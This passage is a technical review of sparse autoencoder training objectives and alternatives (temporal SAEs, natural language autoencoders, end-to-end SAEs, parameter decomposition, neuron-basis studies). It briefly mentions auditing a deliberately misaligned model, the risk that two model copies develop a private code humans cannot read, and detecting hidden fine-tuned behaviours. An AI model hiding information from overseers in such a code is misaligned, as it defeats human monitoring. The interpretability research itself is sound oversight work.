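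They conclude that joint occurrence, not correlation, causes mixing. In the example, mixing can occur without correlation if the missing concept occurs on, say, 60% of inputs. But a rare concept can be present in more than half of the inputs containing another concept only if the two are strongly correlated, so the two explanations mostly agree for sparse features. The example also leaves out biases and assumes a latent contains a concept either fully or not at all.

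Mencattini and colleagues use the theorem to check the SAEBench scores. If a score measures whether latents match single concepts, they argue, it should improve as the limits on L0 and error are loosened. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, the automated interpretability score got worse in 89% of comparisons, and no score clearly improved. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it appears, because the theorem is about the best possible SAE at each limit, while the check compares SAEs produced by training.

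### Using the order of tokens

The ordinary loss treats tokens as independent, although neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why so many latents respond to particular words or punctuation instead of meaning. They assume that an activation combines slowly changing information, such as the subject of a passage, with information about the current token.

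A temporal SAE reserves the first 20% of its latents for the slow part. They form the inner level of a two-level Matryoshka SAE. The new term uses a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}$ be the first group's activations on the later token of pair $i$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. The added loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

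plus the same expression with the earlier and later tokens exchanged. It is low when a token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from other texts. With two pairs, for example, the expression is 0.31 if neighbours match perfectly and tokens from different texts have nothing in common. If the latents had the same values everywhere, it would be 0.69, so the SAE can't satisfy the term by making its latents constant.

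The table shows results for SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Roughness is the largest jump in a latent's activation between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation, averaged over latents.

| | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Roughness, all latents | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Roughness, first 20% | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
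| Roughness, other 80% | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Automated interpretability | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The added term barely worsened reconstruction. It hardly changed the overall roughness but sorted smoother latents into the first group. The term directly rewards that sorting, so classifiers that use a few latents as input provide better evidence. On exam questions, temporal SAEs were clearly better than the other two kinds at identifying the subject and the question a token came from, and about as good at identifying its part of speech. All the tokens in a question share its subject, so this test still favors latents that stay constant across a passage.

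In a test with 30 latents per SAE, Temporal SAEs also gave a better balance between changing the topic of a model's output and keeping the output coherent. They did not reduce absorption, with a rate of 0.24 against 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. They also split letters among slightly more latents, although the paper's text describes the number as lower. Both differences are well within the spread.

The choice of pairs affects which latents the autoencoder learns. In a version for Pythia-160m, Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one from nearby text instead of its immediate neighbour. This raised accuracy at identifying the question by 0.11 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10. The weight of the new term is also a free choice. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies similar terms to video, describes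 this weight as controlling a trade-off between faithful reconstruction and information useful for the task.

The smoothness assumption may also be wrong for some concepts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual latents in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions. It therefore trains SAEs on the average activation over a span, so a latent doesn't have to fire on neighbouring tokens. But averaging discards the positions, so it suits questions about a passage better than questions about a token.

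### Rebuilding activations from a written description

In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers replaced the latents with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The objective is the familiar squared error:

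$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \|\mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $z$ is the description and $\text{AR}$ is the reconstructor. There is no sparsity penalty. The limit is the length of the description, which is under 500 tokens.

Training has two stages. An untrained verbalizer can't read activations and writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. They trained both copies on these summaries, after which the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance. In the second stage, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which gives higher rewards to descriptions that lead to lower error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The second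 stage raised the variance explained to 60–80%.

As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative on tests where the researchers knew something that the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also found causal evidence by editing a description. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" in only about half the attempts.

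The method also helped find the causes of unwanted behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the response. In another test, AI agents had to explain the behavior of a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without seeing the training data, while an SAE didn't reliably help. The autoencoder had an advantage in this test because it started as a copy of the misaligned model and so already contained what that model had learned.

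The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens. On average, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstruction error fell.

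Reconstruction is still a proxy here because any text that the reconstructor can decode gives a low error, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early runs without the first training stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the variance explained went up. The final versions show little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French raised the error only slightly. But their writing quality fell steadily during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimisation would eventually produce a private code. The text is readable mainly because of the first stage and the penalty on drift, which serve the purpose that sparsity was meant to serve in an SAE.

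Changing the reward gives more direct evidence that the error doesn't determine the quality of the text. The verbalizer's reward used the logarithm of the error. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the descriptions were much better written and more coherent at the same variance explained.

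## Can features be defined by the network's own computation?

In 2024, Apollo Research objected that squared error weights a direction by how large the activation is along it, whether or not the network uses that direction. Suppose an activation has a component of size 10 along a direction that no later layer uses, and a component of size 1 along a perpendicular direction that determines the next word. Leaving out the first adds 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the second adds only 1. An SAE limited to one active latent will therefore keep the first direction, even though it has no effect on the output.

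The researchers found a direction in GPT-2 Small that an ordinary SAE represents faithfully even though the direction matters little to the model's predictions. If a feature is something the network computes with, the SAE's training objective should depend on that computation.

### Training on the model's predictions

The Apollo Research team proposed end-to-end SAEs. During training, the SAE's copy replaces the activation, and the rest of the language model turns the copy into a prediction. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The loss compares the new prediction $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ with the original one, $\mathbf{y}$, and keeps the usual L1 penalty:

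$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}},\mathbf{y}) + \phi\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are the same. The coefficient $\phi$ plays the role of $\lambda$. This loss does not require the copy to resemble the activation.

That freedom is also a risk. Suppose that a later layer adds the amounts of two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the total affects the prediction. If the activation is (1, 0) and the copy is (0, 1), the prediction doesn't change and the KL divergence is zero, yet the copy contains nothing that was in the activation. The SAE would have found a different pathway to the same output. A second version of the loss therefore adds the squared error at later layers:

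$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(k)}-\mathbf{x}^{(k)}\|_2^2 .$$

Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\mathbf{x}^{(k)}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ with and without the original activation at layer $l$. In the example, this term would penalise the swap if the two directions still produced different activations at some later layer.

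The researchers trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 Small. The table compares three SAEs from the middle of the model that worsen its predictions by similar amounts. Without an SAE, the model's prediction loss is 3.139.

| SAE trained on | Average L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
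| Predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both new versions did less than 45% as much damage as ordinary SAEs. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAEs more latents or twice the data did not noticeably improve them. Much of what an ordinary SAE represents is therefore largely irrelevant to the model's predictions.

The SAEs trained only on predictions took different pathways, with much larger errors at every later layer than ordinary SAEs, although their predictions were about equally good. Two runs from different random starts also learned quite different latents. Many dictionaries evidently lead to the same output, so matching the output doesn't determine which directions the network uses.

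Adding the later layers to the loss largely fixed both problems. The errors at those layers became almost the same as for ordinary SAEs, and different runs learned similar latents. But this stability again comes from minimizing squared error, this time at the later layers. The Apollo Research team acknowledges that the extra term may encourage latents that matter less to the output.

Latents from the combined version were about as easy for a language model to describe as ordinary ones at the same L0. They were also somewhat less similar to one another, which suggests less feature splitting. But the improvement in predictions is no longer independent evidence that the latents are right, because they were trained directly for it. The researchers responded to this problem by arguing that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance, so performance is a sensible target.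 That is a fair reason to train on it, but we then need other tests of the latents.

End-to-end training also does not remove the incentive for absorption. The merged dictionary for "short" rebuilt every activation perfectly, so it would leave the model's predictions unchanged, and its sparsity penalty would still be lower than the true dictionary's.

### Preserving what a probe can read

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) also departs from squared error. It trains SAEs so that linear probes fitted to their reconstructions give nearly the same predictions as probes fitted to the original activations.

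Take a batch of $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{X}$. A probe fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights with a strength $\rho$, turns any list of targets $\mathbf{t}$ into the predictions $\mathbf{K}_X\mathbf{t}$, where

$$\mathbf{K}_X = \mathbf{X}(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}+n\rho\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top .$$

The new loss term compares this matrix with the one for the SAE's copies. It covers all possible targets at once, so it needs no labels. The ordinary reconstruction error stays in the loss because rotating all the copies together would not change any probe's predictions but would give the language model's later layers the wrong input.

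The standard loss can be equal for two SAEs that distort different information. In a small example from the paper, the batch contains the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per activation and have a squared error of 0.25. With $n\rho = 1$, a probe trained to pick out the first activation gives it a score of 0.5 when fitted to the originals or to the second SAE's reconstructions, but 0.69 when fitted to the first SAE's.

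The new term also gives large directions less of an advantage. Suppose that the only limit is on how many directions the copy can contain. Leaving out a direction with a total squared amount of $s$ in the batch adds $s$ to the squared error, but only

$$\left(\frac{s}{s+n\rho}\right)^2$$

to the new term. With $n\rho=1$, directions with $s=100$ and $s=1$ differ by a factor of 100 in squared error and by a factor of about 4 in the new term. Their order stays the same, so the larger direction still comes first unless the researcher gives some probes more weight than others. On synthetic data, giving more weight to a chosen family of probes reduced the distortion for new members of that family by about a quarter.

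Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small, and the two SAEs in each pair differed only in the new term. The term reduced the distortion of probe predictions by 10.6–11.4% without raising the reconstruction error. The size of this reduction partly reflects how Deshpande chose the term's weight, which was by looking for the smallest one that reduced the distortion by at least 10%. A weight eight times as large reduced the distortion by 24% but raised the reconstruction error by 7%.

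The new SAEs had mixed results on measures outside the loss. They changed the model's predictions on ordinary text 1–3% less than the standard ones did, but accuracy on the task with Mary and John was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. In a single pair of SAEs for Pythia-160m, classifiers that could use only five latents did slightly worse with the new SAE. Deshpande concludes that preserving the information that probes recover, preserving the model's behaviour and isolating concepts are separate goals. The first two can differ because a researcher fits a new probe to the copies, whereas the model's later layers can't adapt to them, so a probe may recover information that the model doesn't use.

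### One latent with many effects

Bricken and colleagues wanted a latent's effects on later layers to fit the description of the inputs that activate it. That would be easiest to check if the latent always had the same effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does.

The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B with an SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, then ran it again with one active latent removed from the reconstruction, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Comparing two reconstructions, rather than a reconstruction and the original activation, kept the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result. They repeated this in many contexts and checked whether each latent's effects lay along one direction, spanned a few directions or spread out with no clear shape.

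They expected the answer to depend on what the latent does. Some latents carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. Others help with an operation whose result depends on the prompt. In one of the tasks, the prompt contains a random sequence of words and then repeats part of it, and the model must give the word that came next the first time. A latent that supports this copying should promote "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another.

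Hardly any latents in the L1, TopK or Matryoshka SAEs had the same effect everywhere. Latents for facts about cities more often had effects confined to a few directions, but usually more than one. The effects of latents for copying and rule-following were mostly diffuse. This comparison is rough, because Hoang and colleagues selected the factual latents by intervention and the others by when they were active. They also had over a thousand factual latents for each SAE, but only 4 to 78 for each copying or rule-following task.

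These results make it harder to define features by their effects. An objective that rewarded latents for always changing the output in the same way would penalise a latent that reliably did one job, such as copying, if the effect of that job depended on the input. An objective that rewarded a consistent operation might be better, but someone would have to specify what counts as the same operation.

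### Splitting the weights

An operation depends on the network's weights, so perhaps we should take apart the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, call their method for this attribution-based parameter decomposition. They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ and look for components of the same length that add up to it:

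$$\boldsymbol{\theta} \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbf{P}_c .$$

Each component should be a mechanism, such as the one that stores the fact that the sky is blue. That mechanism might involve many neurons in several layers. Removing the component should change the output when the network uses the fact and have no effect otherwise.

Infinitely many sets of components add up to the same weights, so the method uses three criteria to choose among them. Faithfulness requires the components to sum to the original weights, and the loss measures any mismatch by squared error. Minimality requires a few components to be enough for each input. Simplicity requires each component to do as little as possible.

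Training for minimality takes three steps:

1. Run the full network on an input, and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
2. Add up only the components with the largest estimated effects, and run the network again with the sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring this output closer to the original. In some cases, the loss also compares activations inside the network, because the same output could come from a different computation.

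The limit on active components applies to a whole batch, as in BatchTopK SAEs.

A component is simpler when its weight matrices have lower rank. A matrix of rank 1 reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output, and each additional rank allows one more independent direction. Rank changes in jumps, so the loss uses a smoother substitute. It raises each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each direction, to a power between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. This sum replaces rank much as the L1 penalty replaces L0.

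The method needs no component for a direction that varies a lot but has no effect on the output, even if leaving that direction out would greatly increase an SAE's reconstruction error.

### What weight decomposition recovered in toy models

Braun and colleagues tested the method on networks whose mechanisms they knew. The simplest network stores five features in two dimensions and rebuilds them. Each feature uses its own column of the weight matrix, so the correct answer is one component per column. Standard matrix decompositions can't find these five components, because they give at most two for a matrix with two rows. The method's components pointed in almost the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were only 89% as long. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 94%. Training on the smaller network was brittle and worked only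 after the researchers changed how they estimated the components' effects.

The next network had 50 neurons and 100 inputs, and had learned to compute approximately $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input. It therefore computed more functions than it had neurons, and each function used several neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. To check them, the researchers removed half of the components at random. The error rose only slightly if they kept the components for the active inputs, but a lot if they removed those too. Some components also contained part of a second function.

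When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, single components covered a function's parts in both layers. No unit in an SAE trained on one layer could do this. But more components combined two functions than in the one-layer case, so the results were less clean.

This is encouraging evidence that the method can find mechanisms that cross neurons and layers, but it comes from very small networks that compute many separate functions, which is the structure the method assumes. This version of the method also needs one backward pass per output to estimate the components' effects, so it would be extremely slow even on a small language model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 possible next tokens.

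The interpretability company Goodfire has since applied parameter decomposition to a language model with a method called VPD. Linsefors notes that VPD found fewer live subcomponents in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons, and gives this as one of four reasons to doubt that MLP neurons are in superposition. The low count is some evidence against superposition, but a method that penalises unnecessary components may also lose real ones. In the toy experiment with 100 functions, Braun and colleagues had to start with 130 components because some died during training.

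### Is minimality another sparsity proxy?

Minimality closely resembles a limit on L0, applied to components instead of latents, and it has some of the same faults. The components were too short, much as the L1 penalty makes latent activations too small. Braun and colleagues suspect that a conflict between minimality and simplicity caused this in the first toy model. In the network with 100 functions, they attribute much of the problem to the batch limit. Some batches had to use more components than they had active inputs, so training spread one function over several components.

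Faithfulness adds a constraint that SAEs lack. Let $\mathbf{P}_S$ be the weights that handle words starting with S, and $\mathbf{P}_{\text{short}}$ the further weights for "short". Absorption would replace the second component with $\mathbf{P}_S + \mathbf{P}_{\text{short}}$, so that "short" needed only one component. But the two components would then add up to $2\mathbf{P}_S + \mathbf{P}_{\text{short}}$, which doesn't match the network's weights. An SAE's directions don't have to add up to a fixed total, so no similar constraint prevents absorption in SAEs.

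Merging both mechanisms into one component would still satisfy faithfulness. As before, "short" makes up 5% of tokens and other words starting with S make up 20%. Suppose each mechanism has rank 1 and the merged component has rank 2.

| | Components per token | Total rank per token |
|---|---|---|
| Two components | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One merged component | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 |

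Minimality favours the merged component, while simplicity favours separate ones. Whether the components merge depends on how many active components the researcher allows and how much weight they give to rank. Minimality is therefore a sparsity proxy too, though a more constrained one, because the components must also reproduce the network's weights and output.

### The case for the network's own neurons

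A network already computes with units, its neurons. Using them as features requires no training objective, so there is no $\lambda$ or dictionary size to choose. Researchers turned away from neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things, and Turner, Wu and Batson still described them as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). They also pointed out that features sharing a low-dimensional residual stream can have large weights between them that are useless or harmful, so even perfect features wouldn't make every weight in a network meaningful.

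In October, Cammarata argued for the opposite view in an essay presented as "a working hypothesis". Cammarata's explanation is that many neurons are mixed because they grow by adding related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

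Cammarata also trained versions of the image model Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but with the improvements 99–100% were, with no change in model size or training data. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If the original neurons had mixed concepts because there were too few neurons, improving the architecture alone should not have stopped the mixing.

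The evidence for language models is less firm. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, with 2–4% unexplained. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what the auditor regards as one thing. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the tools and the models have changed since then, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves.

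Tigges, Kowal and colleagues followed in November with a more systematic study at Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. They defined a neuron's job by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than by how similar the texts that activate it look. By this definition, most neurons had either a single job or one that mattered far more than the others.

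They also tested how much of the neurons' activity the model needs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each token raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested them in three ways:

- A judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
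- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description, recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the best evidence of the three, because it tests whether a description captures what the model relies on the neuron for. Telling activating passages from random text is a much easier test, and Heap and colleagues used random models to show that a unit can pass such tests without having learned anything. The evidence also comes mainly from strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

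Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention "John". The finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once is compatible with earlier reports of mixed inputs, because it defines a neuron's job by what the neuron adds rather than by what makes it fire.

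The companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. SAEs also tend to do worse than trained classifiers, so neurons, which require no training, don't have to do very well to compete with SAEs.

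### When a mixed neuron lowers the loss

The one-neuron calculation by Bricken and colleagues, in which firing for two of the four features gives a lower loss than firing for one, is still a reason to expect some mixing. We can see why by writing the loss as the uncertainty about the next token minus the information in the neuron's state:

$$\text{loss} = H(\text{next token}) - H(\text{neuron on or off}).$$

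Here $H$ is entropy, which for four equally common tokens is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. A neuron that is on a quarter of the time provides 0.56 nats of information, and one that is on half the time provides 0.69, the maximum for an on/off neuron. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires on half the inputs, regardless of what those inputs have in common.

The result depends on how common the features are. If one feature occurs on 70% of inputs and the others on 10% each, a neuron for the common feature alone gives a loss of 0.33, and adding a second feature to that neuron raises the loss to 0.44. Mixing also stops being useful once there are enough neurons. With three neurons, one for each of three features, the absence of all three indicates the fourth, so the network can predict perfectly.

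Bricken and colleagues concluded that language models will generally mix features even when superposition is impossible. They thought that SAEs might avoid this, because under squared error a unit that mixes features may do no better than a unit that represents only one, but hedging is a counterexample.

Cammarata agrees that a network with too few neurons combines several features in one neuron, but disagrees about which features it combines. In the calculation, all four features are unrelated and any pair gives the same loss, so the choice of pair is arbitrary. In the retrained image models, neurons in smaller networks combined different kinds of car, which are related features. The calculation shows that the training loss doesn't rule out arbitrary mixtures, but it can't show how common they are when related features are available to combine.

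### Replies to the neuron studies

Goodfire's figures on how few neurons matter all came from one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stop its loss from rising more than 2.9%. Within each family of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

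| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% that Goodfire reported. Part of the gap comes from a difference in counting. Goodfire's model has one expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left that expert untouched and excluded it from the total. With the expert included, that model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if the rule ranks all the neurons together.

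These counts cover all layers, whereas an SAE's L0 covers only one, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone who wanted to explain one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model completely would have to consider hundreds of thousands of neurons. This makes it hard to use neurons as a short description, but it isn't evidence that any particular neuron is mixed. The reply doesn't test the 90% estimate, but a labelling study to test it is under way.

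In the same reply, inneratom-ai also asks whether experts make neurons look cleaner than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, a neuron's strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router had sent to its expert. Grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore comes from sorting tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

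Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), accepts most of Goodfire's results but points out that the field began partly to explain and predict behaviour outside the training data. A neuron's weak or rare activations could barely affect the average loss on ordinary text but matter a great deal on an unusual prompt. The same worry applies to end-to-end SAEs and to minimality, since both measure importance by effects on the inputs used in training. Shone and Dunlap's second study is slightly relevant here, because neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had fine-tuned to have them.
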